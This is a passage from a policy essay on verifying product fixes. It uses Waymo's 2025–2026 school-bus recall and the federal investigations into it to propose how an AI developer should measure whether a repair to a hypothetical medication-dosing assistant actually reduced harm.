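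American regulators ask similar questions about cars. In a letter titled *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, about cars that had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA wanted to know how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, what caused each incident and what part remote staff had played. It requested details of every relevant design change since March 2020 and those planned for the next 120 days, along with the company's tests and the criteria for passing them. It also asked whether Waymo had withdrawn the old software.

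### Waymo and the school buses

The recall that followed is a useful comparison because Waymo, like an AI developer, controls its product after release and can update every copy. According to Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

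| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | First release of the faulty software |
| September 22 | First known violation with this cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
| March 25 | Another violation in Austin |
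| November 9 | NHTSA announces a review of whether the recall worked |

Waymo changed the software so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over staying still, which was a broader repair than a patch for one street or one type of bus. The report listed 12 citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

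Violations continued. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Austin's school district counted five in November after an update, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a violation in March.

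The violation on January 12 had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this.

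Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after Waymo had finished the update. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because police don't cite every violation, and the first known one, in September 2025, brought no citation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the failure rate has fallen without knowing how many buses the cars encountered.

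### What an adequate repair would have to measure

A repair standard for an assistant, as for Waymo's cars, should measure the harmful outcome and not only the cause the developer found. The dosing assistant's developer might correct a flawed reward signal and confirm that the model now asks about kidney function, but patients could still get dangerous doses from an outdated drug reference, or from a router that sends their questions to an older model. The test therefore has to cover the complete product, including its classifiers, memory and any human reviewers. It also has to check for similar failures and over-refusal.

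The developer must also compare the number of failures with the number of opportunities to fail, over a long enough period. In the earlier invented example, the assistant gave 100 dangerous doses a year, which led to 20 serious injuries. Suppose a repair is meant to prevent 60% of them. After six months, the developer would expect 4 injuries instead of 10. If the repair had done nothing, there would still be about a 3% chance of seeing 4 or fewer. Counting dangerous doses gives an answer sooner. After one month, the developer would expect about 3 instead of 8, and the chance of seeing 3 or fewer with a useless repair would again be about 3%. This works only if someone with medical knowledge checks enough conversations to find the dangerous doses.

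These calculations assume that people ask the same number of questions as before, and that the developer chose the measure and the pass mark in advance. A developer that picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that improved. The developer should also repeat the test on the next model, which may inherit the failure.

If developers had to meet a demanding standard before they changed anything, people would go on receiving dangerous doses while the tests ran. Regulators can avoid this by separating temporary repairs from final ones. In another Waymo recall, of 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them drive into standing water, NHTSA (2026) distinguished the company's interim remedy from the final remedy, which was still missing, and asked for the final one. An AI developer could likewise block dosing questions from kidney patients at once, provided it also had a deadline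 for repairing the design and showing that the repair worked.
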